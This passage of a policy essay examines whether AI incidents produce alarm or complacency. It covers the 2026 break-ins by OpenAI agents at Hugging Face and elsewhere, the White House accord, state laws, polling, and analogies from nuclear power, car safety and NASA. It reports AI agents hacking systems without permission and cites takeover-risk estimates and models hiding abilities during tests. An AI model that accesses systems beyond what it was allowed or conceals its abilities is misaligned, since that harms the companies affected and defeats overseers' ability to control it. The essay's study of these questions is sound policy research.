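The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere followed. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people could lose control of AI systems that act on their own or improve themselves. That year, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can't usually stop a training run, but their employers would struggle to replace so many of them, so the letter carries more weight than a petition from outsiders.

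Trump at first rejected any new guardrails because he thought they would benefit China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). About two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (His administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

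In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The models' misbehaviour seems to have shaped the accord more than their capabilities did. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what the models had done that summer. The accord does not limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may train the next one.

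In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force told laboratories to disclose incidents and said it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. No new federal law backs this demand, but one of the four officials chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and sue them.

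Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation.

### Laws that bind developers

The accord looks modest beside the laws that legislators had already passed:

| Law | What developers must do | When it applies |
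|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Meet rules on safety, documentation and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Since January 2026 |
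| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Undergo safety audits | Audits from 2028 |

The EU, California and New York adopted their laws before the summer of 2026, so their legislators acted on what AI could already do and on forecasts of what it might do next. Crowell & Moring, however, attributes the recent wave of state lawmaking partly to the break-ins. In autumn 2026 California added SB 813 and AB 1405, on validating AI auditors. They address a gap in the accord, which, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor and no single testing method.

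The EU's delay to its rules for high-risk AI uses took effect on 27 July, but on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Social Europe describes the delay as part of a wider move by Western governments towards lighter rules, for the sake of productivity, scientific progress and military advantage. It does not list confidence in safety work among the motives, so the delay is weak evidence for the complacency effect.

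Congress has passed no comparable law, but the November 2026 midterm elections made one more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on risk management and outside evaluation. Her new version would require more incident reports, and disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. It would override only state laws that are less strict. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety.

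Trump could still veto the result. Congress can override a veto with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even united Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than any other events to build support in Congress. He guesses that overcoming Trump's opposition will take another event at least as shocking. He suggests that, until then, Congress could attach AI rules to bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and question company staff under oath.

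### Two readings of the accord

The accord can be read as an example of the alarm effect. AI agents broke into companies, their makers admitted it, and President Trump, who had dismissed guardrails, accepted some within about two weeks. The timing fits this reading, but what he accepted falls short of restraint. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so the accord mainly adds the auditor and the board committee. Trump also continued to support rapid AI development.

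On the other reading, the companies' promises took the place of binding rules. The administration clearly preferred promises. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to the accord, turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", which leaves open whether and when that should happen.

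There is also some evidence of premature reassurance. The day after the signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In early December the companies were still promising to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and they planned for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Zuckerberg's statement therefore came four months before the last of the four safeguards was due.

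However, a promise displaces a rule only if somebody would otherwise have adopted the rule. A federal law was unlikely in September, since the president opposed one and could veto it. The accord doesn't seem to have reduced the pressure for legislation either, because the FRONTIER Act became stricter in the following weeks. It is more plausible that the accord displaced a rule inside the White House. The June order at least gave the government a role in examining models, and Crowell & Moring describes the accord as a step in the other direction. If officials were considering a stricter version of the June system, the accord may have replaced it.

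The accord also has a legal weakness that a statute could avoid. Its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, and competitors who do that risk accusations of collusion. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company that sincerely wants to slow down with its rivals therefore has good reason to ask for a law requiring them all to do so.

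### Public opinion before and after

It is hard to tell from polls whether a particular event alarmed the public, because pollsters rarely ask the same question just before and just after it. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare.

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 52 percent in August 2023, when many people had tried it or read about it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share was still about half three years later, although models had become far more capable. The jump fits the alarm effect, and the plateau fits habituation. But a question that offers only "more concerned" or "more excited" can't show whether people who were already concerned have become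 frightened.

Answers to other repeated survey questions did change. In a YouGov series, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, a year before the break-ins. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73 percent the year before. Among adults under 30, the figure rose by 13 points.

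YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups saw the same AI progress and incidents, so visible capability can't be the whole explanation. People may also be influenced by politicians, and Trump was telling his supporters that AI needed no new guardrails.

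Polls show that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast well before the Hugging Face attack. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a January 2026 Fox News poll in which 59 percent thought so. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports 71 percent in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll taken after the attack. The pollsters and their methods differ, so the lower figure after the attack doesn't mean that people had relaxed, but these polls show no sudden surge in alarm.

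Support for a pause depends heavily on the options people are given. In a poll from mid-September, 48 percent of 2,064 adults wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). When Quinnipiac University's September poll also offered the option of slowing down, only 30 percent chose a pause, while 47 percent chose to slow down and 14 percent preferred the current pace, according to Elbalad News' *استطلاع*. Advocates of a pause and advocates of milder rules could each claim public support.

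The public's alarm doesn't come mainly from using AI. About a third of respondents in a survey reported in *Itt a felmérés* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, had never used AI software or had used it only very rarely. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, commented that fear was running ahead of experience. Warnings may matter more than demonstrations. Almost one in four adults in Britain told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. However, people are not very reliable judges of why they changed a habit.

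Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested how headlines about AI affect public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Because the researchers decided who saw which headlines, they could separate the headlines' effect from that of other news. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

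A survey in 11 countries, described in Social Europe, presented different scenarios for AI's effect on jobs. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when firms cut jobs without making extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs also appeared. Economic reassurance can therefore reduce support for regulation. Neither study compared responses to a demonstration of what a model can do with responses to a company's assurance that it is safe. That comparison would bear most directly on the alarm and complacency effects.

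Concerns about jobs and electricity also make the election result harder to interpret. More than half of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, but the question didn't separate AI from data centres. In a poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 percent named job losses. A legislator who promises to limit data centres may be responding to those voters without doing anything about misaligned AI.

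### Whether political will is the constraint

Some people who lobby for AI safety argue that political will is now scarcer than research. They point out that companies leave many known precautions unused. SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, gave Anthropic its highest score, 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score 59 percent without any new research.

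Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world tries roughly as hard to prevent one as it does now. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he first put the risk at 7 percent and later at 19 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but even his later figures imply that political will could remove more than half of the risk.

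According to the same advocates, few decision-makers have thought about the problem. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent of the total, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. That number had doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. At that rate, a majority would have discussed these topics by autumn 2027, though that wouldn't mean they were ready to vote for limits. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7 percent raised loss of control, and fewer than 1 percent explicitly raised human extinction or something similar.

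A 2025 estimate found about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. One argument for shifting this balance toward advocacy is that policy research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so each researcher's work is worth less when there are few advocates to use it. If advocacy is also currently more valuable than alignment research, an alignment researcher who becomes a lobbyist makes people safer even though the move raises the ratio of capabilities work to alignment work.

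Advocates also doubt that a warning shot would be enough to persuade people. For an event to change people's minds, they must already believe that such an event would prove AI dangerous, recognise it quickly and see an obvious next step. One advocate found that Anthropic's Mythos model made officials in ministers' offices take cyberattacks more seriously but hardly affected their views on loss of control, and some asked whether it was all hype. The Hugging Face attack seems to have had a similarly narrow effect on the accord, which promises that models will not hack. Wiblin thinks politicians may become 10 or 100 times more willing to act after a severe incident, so experts should draft good laws now, before an angry public demands quick ones.

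The argument is strongest for precautions that companies already know how to take. But several of its proponents run advocacy organisations that would benefit from the change they recommend. It also treats political will as a single quantity. In the United States, much of it already exists. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards. The obstacle is the president's veto, which more meetings with sympathetic legislators won't remove. Rules also depend on research. Hasty rules may be hard to correct, which is why some people who take superintelligence seriously still prefer light regulation.

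### Governments that race when alarmed

A more serious objection is that an alarmed government may want to get ahead in AI. Advocates themselves report that after Mythos, European officials became keener to have their own AI, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has said she is open to calls for limits on AI development and has invited the heads of the main laboratories to talks. Meanwhile, the EU has been investing billions in supercomputers to catch up with the United States and China.

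The United States has the same mixture of aims. Trump asked his Super Intelligence Force both to report on risks and to ensure that America keeps leading the world in AI. Chinese officials described Amodei's proposal to pace development as an American attempt to contain China. But on 25 September, Washington announced a regular dialogue with Beijing and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help both governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

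Voters' wishes can conflict too. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans want AI development to slow down, but most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down as well. In Canada and Britain, by contrast, 53 percent would let their country fall behind in exchange for safety, which is easier to accept in a country that isn't leading.

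Governments can also step up racing and regulation at the same time. In November, after a security scandal at Nvidia, House leaders of both parties backed adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. That gave the limits a clearer path to becoming law than the FRONTIER Act had. They would restrict the computing power China can buy, but not the systems American companies may train.

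## What accidents and safety measures in other technologies show

AI's record is short, and most of its serious incidents happened within one summer. Cars, nuclear reactors, disease laboratories and the space shuttle have much longer records, which show how people react to accidents and to safety measures. Nobody has counted across these fields how often accidents lead to caution or safety measures lead to carelessness, so the evidence consists of individual cases and a few careful studies.

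### Accidents that changed policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a policy failure. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. The highly visible damage caused public outrage, and Congress passed a law the next year. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less tangible effects and less concrete political results.

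Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied focusing events such as accidents. He found that most of them change which issues dominate their field, and that interest groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it.

The accident at Three Mile Island changed how Americans ran reactors. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. The power companies also set up an institute to inspect their plants, since another accident at any one plant could have ruined all the companies.

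The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 did far more damage. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), two workers died within hours and 22 within the following month, and one estimate puts later cancer deaths at 4,000. The Soviet government at first told nobody abroad, and Sweden discovered the accident two days later from radiation at one of its own plants. By September, governments had adopted a treaty that requires countries to report such accidents. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. Italy shut its reactors after Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, but France kept building them.

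Alarm clearly led to caution in these cases, though there were sometimes financial reasons for caution too. American power companies had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because building costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Caution about one danger also does not always reduce harm overall. Where coal replaced nuclear power, air pollution probably killed more people than the reactors would have.

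### Soares's argument from the pandemic

Research on enhanced pathogens is the usual counterexample. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism so that it can do something new. The organisms range from harmless bacteria to viruses that could cause a pandemic (Evans and Muldoon, 2021). Some of this work is useful, such as making a strain of the MERS coronavirus that infects mice so that researchers can study the human disease. A 2011 American policy covered only influenza. After a series of laboratory safety scares in 2014, the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses for about three years.

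Then came COVID-19. In October 2022 Nate Soares, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, used the response to it to argue against relying on governments to deal with AI. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The pandemic was an enormous warning shot, which cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
2. Restricting dangerous pathogen research afterwards should have been fairly easy, since public money often pays for it and few people profit from it.
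3. Early in 2021, he had urged people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good it can) to work on this as practice for AI. They achieved "approximately nothing", and governments went on funding the research.
4. Restricting AI is much harder, because huge economic forces favour it and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. Anyone who expects governments to act sensibly after an AI warning shot therefore has to explain why they will do so much better next time.

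The argument depends on the pandemic being a test of whether governments will restrict laboratories, but scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from one. Soares's third step was also disputed from the start. One reader of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and came away thinking that influence was easy to get. The step became weaker in May 2025, when President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with poor oversight, and suspended it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. That was more than five years after the pandemic began, under an administration that blamed a Chinese laboratory. Soares had acknowledged that governments might do better once sympathetic advisers became more senior, though he was sceptical.

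Daniel Kokotajlo replied that governments are "big and diverse and crazy", and can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one, so a single failure is limited evidence. Other readers looked for harder tasks that governments had managed. One proposed slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, which countries have far stronger reasons to want than risky virus experiments. Another answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could coerce smaller states. Readers also mentioned the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the taboo on chemical weapons. But many people want powerful AI, and one reader said the researcher Anders Sandberg had concluded from such cases that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them".

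Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on alignment, thought Soares was looking at the wrong decision-makers. They hoped a warning shot would change what AI companies did, for instance by helping alignment researchers get their techniques adopted. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack support the view that an incident can change a company's behavior, at least when the changes are repairs and short delays.

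Two forecasts in the same discussion show how differently people who take AI risk seriously can see warning shots. Thomas Larsen put the chance of one at under 10 percent. If it happened, he gave about an 80 percent chance that society would become more careful and put more resources into alignment, and then a 70 percent chance that this would be enough. The product is at most 5.6 percent. Lifland multiplied four numbers:

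| Condition | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People working on alignment have a good plan for it | 50% |
| They have enough influence to carry it out | 35% |
| The plan turns disaster into a good outcome | 5% |
| **All four** | **0.66%** |

Larsen thought a warning shot was unlikely but would do a lot of good, while Lifland thought one was likely but would do little. If the Hugging Face attack counts as a warning shot, it came sooner than Larsen expected. He also expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment research, but it has done much less than that. Lifland's forecast is low mainly because of its last step, which would keep it at 5 percent even if a warning shot were certain, the plan perfect and influence unlimited.

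### Why some events changed policy and others did not

| Event | Was the cause clear? | Was a proposal ready? | Who pressed for change? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Yes | Yes, after years of failed bills | Fishing communities, environmental groups | A federal law within 17 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, in outline | Yes, for reporting accidents | Neighbouring countries | A treaty within five months |
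| Laboratory scares, 2014 | Yes | Partly | Scientists who already opposed the riskiest experiments | A funding pause |
| COVID-19 | No | Partly, but with no agreement on which experiments to restrict | Few organised groups | Little at first, then the order of 2025 |

People know what to fix when the cause of an accident is clear, but the cause is hard to establish when somebody hides the evidence. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet laboratory and killed 68 people within six weeks. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. But a clear cause can also keep the response narrow. Three Mile Island led to better-trained operators, much as the break-ins of 2026 led AI companies to promise that their models would not hack.

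A ready proposal saves time while politicians are still paying attention, and several researchers have been trying to prepare one for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that borrows from nuclear regulators, accident reporting and liability law. Nuclear liability law often makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents and requires it to carry insurance.

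Even a good proposal can be dropped in negotiations if it lacks an organised constituency. One reply to Soares said that Congress cut $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill because its supporters had the connections to get the money into the plan but not the strength to protect it against competing interests. Another reply cited a success, a foundation's eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped bring in drug price negotiation by Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

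These cases are a small and biased sample, since people remember accidents that led to famous laws and forget most of the rest. It is also easy to judge in hindsight that a proposal was "ready" because it passed. The three conditions therefore explain past responses better than they predict future ones.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from car safety. In the 1960s the American government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20 percent higher without them. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) asked whether people had responded by driving more dangerously. He fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, based on factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, and projected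 it forward to 1972. Actual death rates were about as high as projected, and a rise in deaths among people outside cars seemed to have offset a fall in deaths among occupants.

If Peltzman was right, drivers offset the whole benefit of the safety rules by driving faster or less carefully, and some of the resulting harm fell on pedestrians. That resembles the dangerous valley, where a developer gains from a safer system while outsiders suffer. But his conclusion depended on guessing how many people would have died without the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. Motorcycling also grew rapidly in those years, so deaths outside cars could have risen even if car drivers had not changed their behaviour.

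Later estimates disagree about the size of the offset:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used figures over time. They found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the devices appeared to "swamp" it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated Peltzman's model again with richer data and found little or no offset.
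- Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?*, found an offset large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely.

Most of this work relied on totals for whole states or countries, which don't show whether the people with safer cars were the ones who drove differently. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied airbags and antilock brakes using data on individual drivers, and allowed for careful drivers being more likely to buy these devices. The devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers responded to the extra safety by driving faster. No method is ideal, because police records mostly cover people who crashed, and nobody in a driving simulator risks being hurt.

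Motor racing is a closer comparison for AI companies, because drivers win by taking risks that their rivals avoid. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study of a head and neck restraint that the American NASCAR series made compulsory. The restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race.

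If, to use invented numbers, accidents rose by half but each was 90 percent less likely to cause a serious injury, serious injuries would still fall by 85 percent. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who is near the track. A neck restraint protects the driver but not spectators, so the extra accidents could leave spectators worse off. AI safeguards that mainly protect the developer could likewise leave other people worse off.

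The road studies make some risk compensation likely, but it could offset anywhere from almost none to all of the safety benefit. Gan's estimate that laboratories would offset 26 to 34 percent of a safety gain by taking more risk is well within that range. The Formula One evidence is a reason to expect more compensation when competition is fierce, though it covers only one sport over eleven seasons.

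### How NASA got used to faults

Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and on several flights hot gas eroded them. In January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke up with seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and had come to think it was safe to fly with. She rejects the idea that somebody had kept the problem from the agency's leaders.

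She explains this partly by the pattern in which the warnings arrived:

- **Mixed signals.** A flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem.
- **Weak signals.** Some damage went beyond what NASA had accepted, but the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur.
- **Routine signals.** Eventually erosion happened so often that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

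Each NASA review compared new O-ring damage with what the previous review had allowed, so the limit shifted gradually without anyone deciding on a large change. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers had used a heat-resistant putty as extra protection, and that the shuttle's repeated safe returns suggested such fixes worked.

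The 24 successful shuttle launches before the Challenger disaster were not strong evidence that the shuttle was safe, though they felt like it. If each launch had a 4 percent chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen about 38 percent of the time.

This is mostly habituation, which requires no safety work. But NASA's safety procedures also contributed. Before each launch, a four-level review examined the engineers' risk assessments. The higher levels depended on the same engineers for their information, so they confirmed the earlier judgments. Staff who had followed every rule believed they had done everything possible. Vaughan's account is therefore good evidence that a serious, well-intentioned safety process can produce complacency. It also suggests checking whether an AI company's reviewers can get evidence that the development team did not supply.

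An obvious threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, always alarmed NASA enough to stop flying despite schedule pressure. But that pressure kept it from delaying launches to fully analyze ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, such as those with the O-rings.

The effect of *Challenger* also wore off. After the accident, NASA stopped flights for over two and a half years, improved its tracking of faults and gave engineers a place at every level of the review. It set up a central safety office, but the office did not get the direct authority the official investigation had demanded, and safety offices at the space centres still took their funding from the activities they oversaw. Political and budget decisions later undermined other reforms. Meanwhile, pieces of foam kept breaking off and hitting the shuttle, and NASA got used to that too. In 2003 foam damage destroyed *Columbia*,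 again with seven people on board. A few days later, the programme's manager said they had been "comfortable with" the foam.

### Voluntary rules and support for laws

A company can also make decision-makers complacent by regulating itself just enough to make a law look unnecessary. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this with survey experiments that compared people's support for government rules with and without voluntary action by an industry. They found that modest voluntary measures could reduce support for stricter rules. In a summary for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra writes that companies may hope to persuade citizens, activist groups and politicians, among others. He suggests that stock exchanges, for example, may discourage governments from imposing a tax by automatically halting trading when prices plunge.

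The experiments are more useful than most case histories because the researchers decided who heard about the voluntary measures. Still, lower support in a survey does not necessarily stop a law from passing, and real campaigners would soon tell people what the voluntary measures left out. In an economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

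How much this matters depends on how likely a law was in the first place. Suppose a law would reduce harm by 60 percent and would replace voluntary measures that reduce it by 20 percent.

| Chance of a law without voluntary measures | Chance of a law with them, at which the two policies are equally good |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 33% | 0% |

Voluntary measures do harm if a law was very likely to pass and they even slightly reduce its chances, but they help if the law had less than a one in three chance, even if they prevent it entirely. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the White House accord could be useful when Congress was unlikely to act and harmful when it was ready to.

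Self-regulation can also work alongside the law. After Three Mile Island, American power companies founded an institute that inspected their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its powers, so the companies could not offer the institute's inspections as a substitute for government regulation.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI changes faster than any of these technologies. One reply to Soares estimated that a significant American law normally takes six to ten years to pass. Oil tankers hardly changed while Congress argued about them, so a bill written in the 1970s was still relevant in 1989. An AI law written six years ago would predate ChatGPT. A good safety record is also weaker evidence of safety for AI. The shuttle's 24 launches involved much the same vehicle, whereas the next AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

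Competition is also different in AI. Power companies don't usually take customers from each other by running reactors faster, so they lose little by sharing what they learn about safety. NASA faced pressure over budgets and schedules, but it did not risk losing the shuttle programme to a rival if it delayed a launch by a month. One of Soares's defenders quoted a comment by Yudkowsky that nuclear bombs do not produce a stream of gold that grows until, at some unpredictable point, it ignites the atmosphere. AI developers may face something like that, since more capable systems earn more money and nobody knows which increase in capability will be disastrous. Alarm about AI would have to overcome much stronger incentives than alarm about reactors or pathogens did.

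Finally, AI may not cause small harms before it causes a large one. Roads kill thousands of people every year, so researchers can measure whether a safety device works and correct a mistaken rule. NASA had years of warning before an O-ring failed, though it misread the warning. The AI break-ins of 2026 were warnings of this kind, but a system that behaved well until it could do lasting damage would give none, and its record until then would look the same as a safe system's.

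## Which evidence would tell the two effects apart, and what to do meanwhile

People who make decisions about AI have only a few serious incidents to go on, whereas road safety researchers could learn from decades of accidents. The same pause can also look like alarm, complacency or good business. But the hypotheses that these decisions are driven mainly by alarm, by complacency, or by money and rivalry lead to different predictions.

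### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses are easiest to compare when one thing changes at a time. For example, a new model might solve problems that no earlier model could, without harming anyone. An old model might delete a customer's files. Or researchers might find a way to make an existing model deceive its users half as often.

| Event | If alarm dominates | If complacency dominates | If money and rivalry dominate |
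|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump without a failure | Longer testing and a narrower release, although nothing has gone wrong | A normal release, as long as a reassuring safety report comes with it | A faster release, which rivals hurry to match |
| Failure without a capability jump | Repairs, and more caution about stronger systems | A pause until the company can point to a fix | Repairs where customers or courts would punish the company |
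| Safety result with capability unchanged | A slightly wider release, in proportion to the protection gained | A much earlier or wider release, even if the result is weak | No change, unless the result helps to sell the product |

Failures are the least informative of these events, because a company would repair its systems under any of the three hypotheses. A capability jump without a failure is a good test of alarm, since only the alarm hypothesis predicts caution. Decision-makers can get used to these jumps, though, so researchers should also check whether the response fades from one jump to the next.

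The best test of complacency is how a company responds to safety results, particularly if researchers can compare its responses to strong and weak ones. A company that reacts sensibly will expand a release much less after a weak result than after a strong one. If it reacts about equally to both, a little safety work reassures it almost as much as a lot. To rule out a commercial motive, researchers should use results about something customers hardly notice, such as whether a model hides its abilities during tests.

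Both hypotheses may also be true, but of different people. A legislator could be alarmed by the same model that an executive is rushing to sell.

### What to measure

Researchers could follow four outcomes:

- **Days from training to release.** More days suggest more caution, but a company may also be fixing an unfinished product. Developers keep training models in stages, so researchers need to choose a fixed starting point, such as the end of pretraining.
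- **Breadth of access.** This includes how many people can use a model, which tools it can operate and whether the company's own staff already rely on it.
- **Safety's share of spending.** The definition of safety has to stay the same from year to year. Researchers should also separate repairs after a break-in from work on future systems.
- **Binding rules passed.** A rule counts if somebody can enforce it. Laws take so long that committee votes and fines are better early signs.

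The size of a change matters as much as its direction, so researchers also need an independent estimate of how much protection a safety method gives.

### Why the record is weak evidence

Capability jumps and failures have mostly happened together. Suppose a decision-maker's caution rises by *a* after a capability jump and by *b* after a failure. If every event in the record involves both, researchers can estimate only *a* + *b*. If the total is six, the capability jump could account for all of it or none of it. The attack on Hugging Face involved both, because it showed what OpenAI's agents could do and that they would do it without permission.

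A survey of officials has the same problem. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and it rose more among Republicans (43 to 68 percent) than among Democrats (75 to 84 percent). The share who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

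GPT-4, Bing's badly behaved chatbot and the open letter calling for a pause all appeared between the two surveys, as ChatGPT did, so Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences on the jump in support, which looks like alarm after ChatGPT. They still think it reasonable to expect similar jumps as AI advances, but that would be true only if capability caused much of the first one.

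Companies write safety reports for models they already plan to release, so counting how often a launch followed a safety result would show a strong pattern under all three hypotheses.

Companies also have much control over what outsiders learn. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The study compares the risks that companies disclosed to American investors with recorded AI incidents, starting from 9,001 in three public databases. This is a good way to find risks a company left out, but it can't detect anything that never reached a database, such as a worrying test result that stayed inside the company.

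Selective reporting can badly distort the record. Suppose a company gets 20 worrying test results, delays a release after ten of them and launches anyway after the other ten. If the public hears about eight of the delays and two of the launches, the company will seem to have delayed after 80 percent of worrying results, when the real figure is 50 percent.

### Event studies

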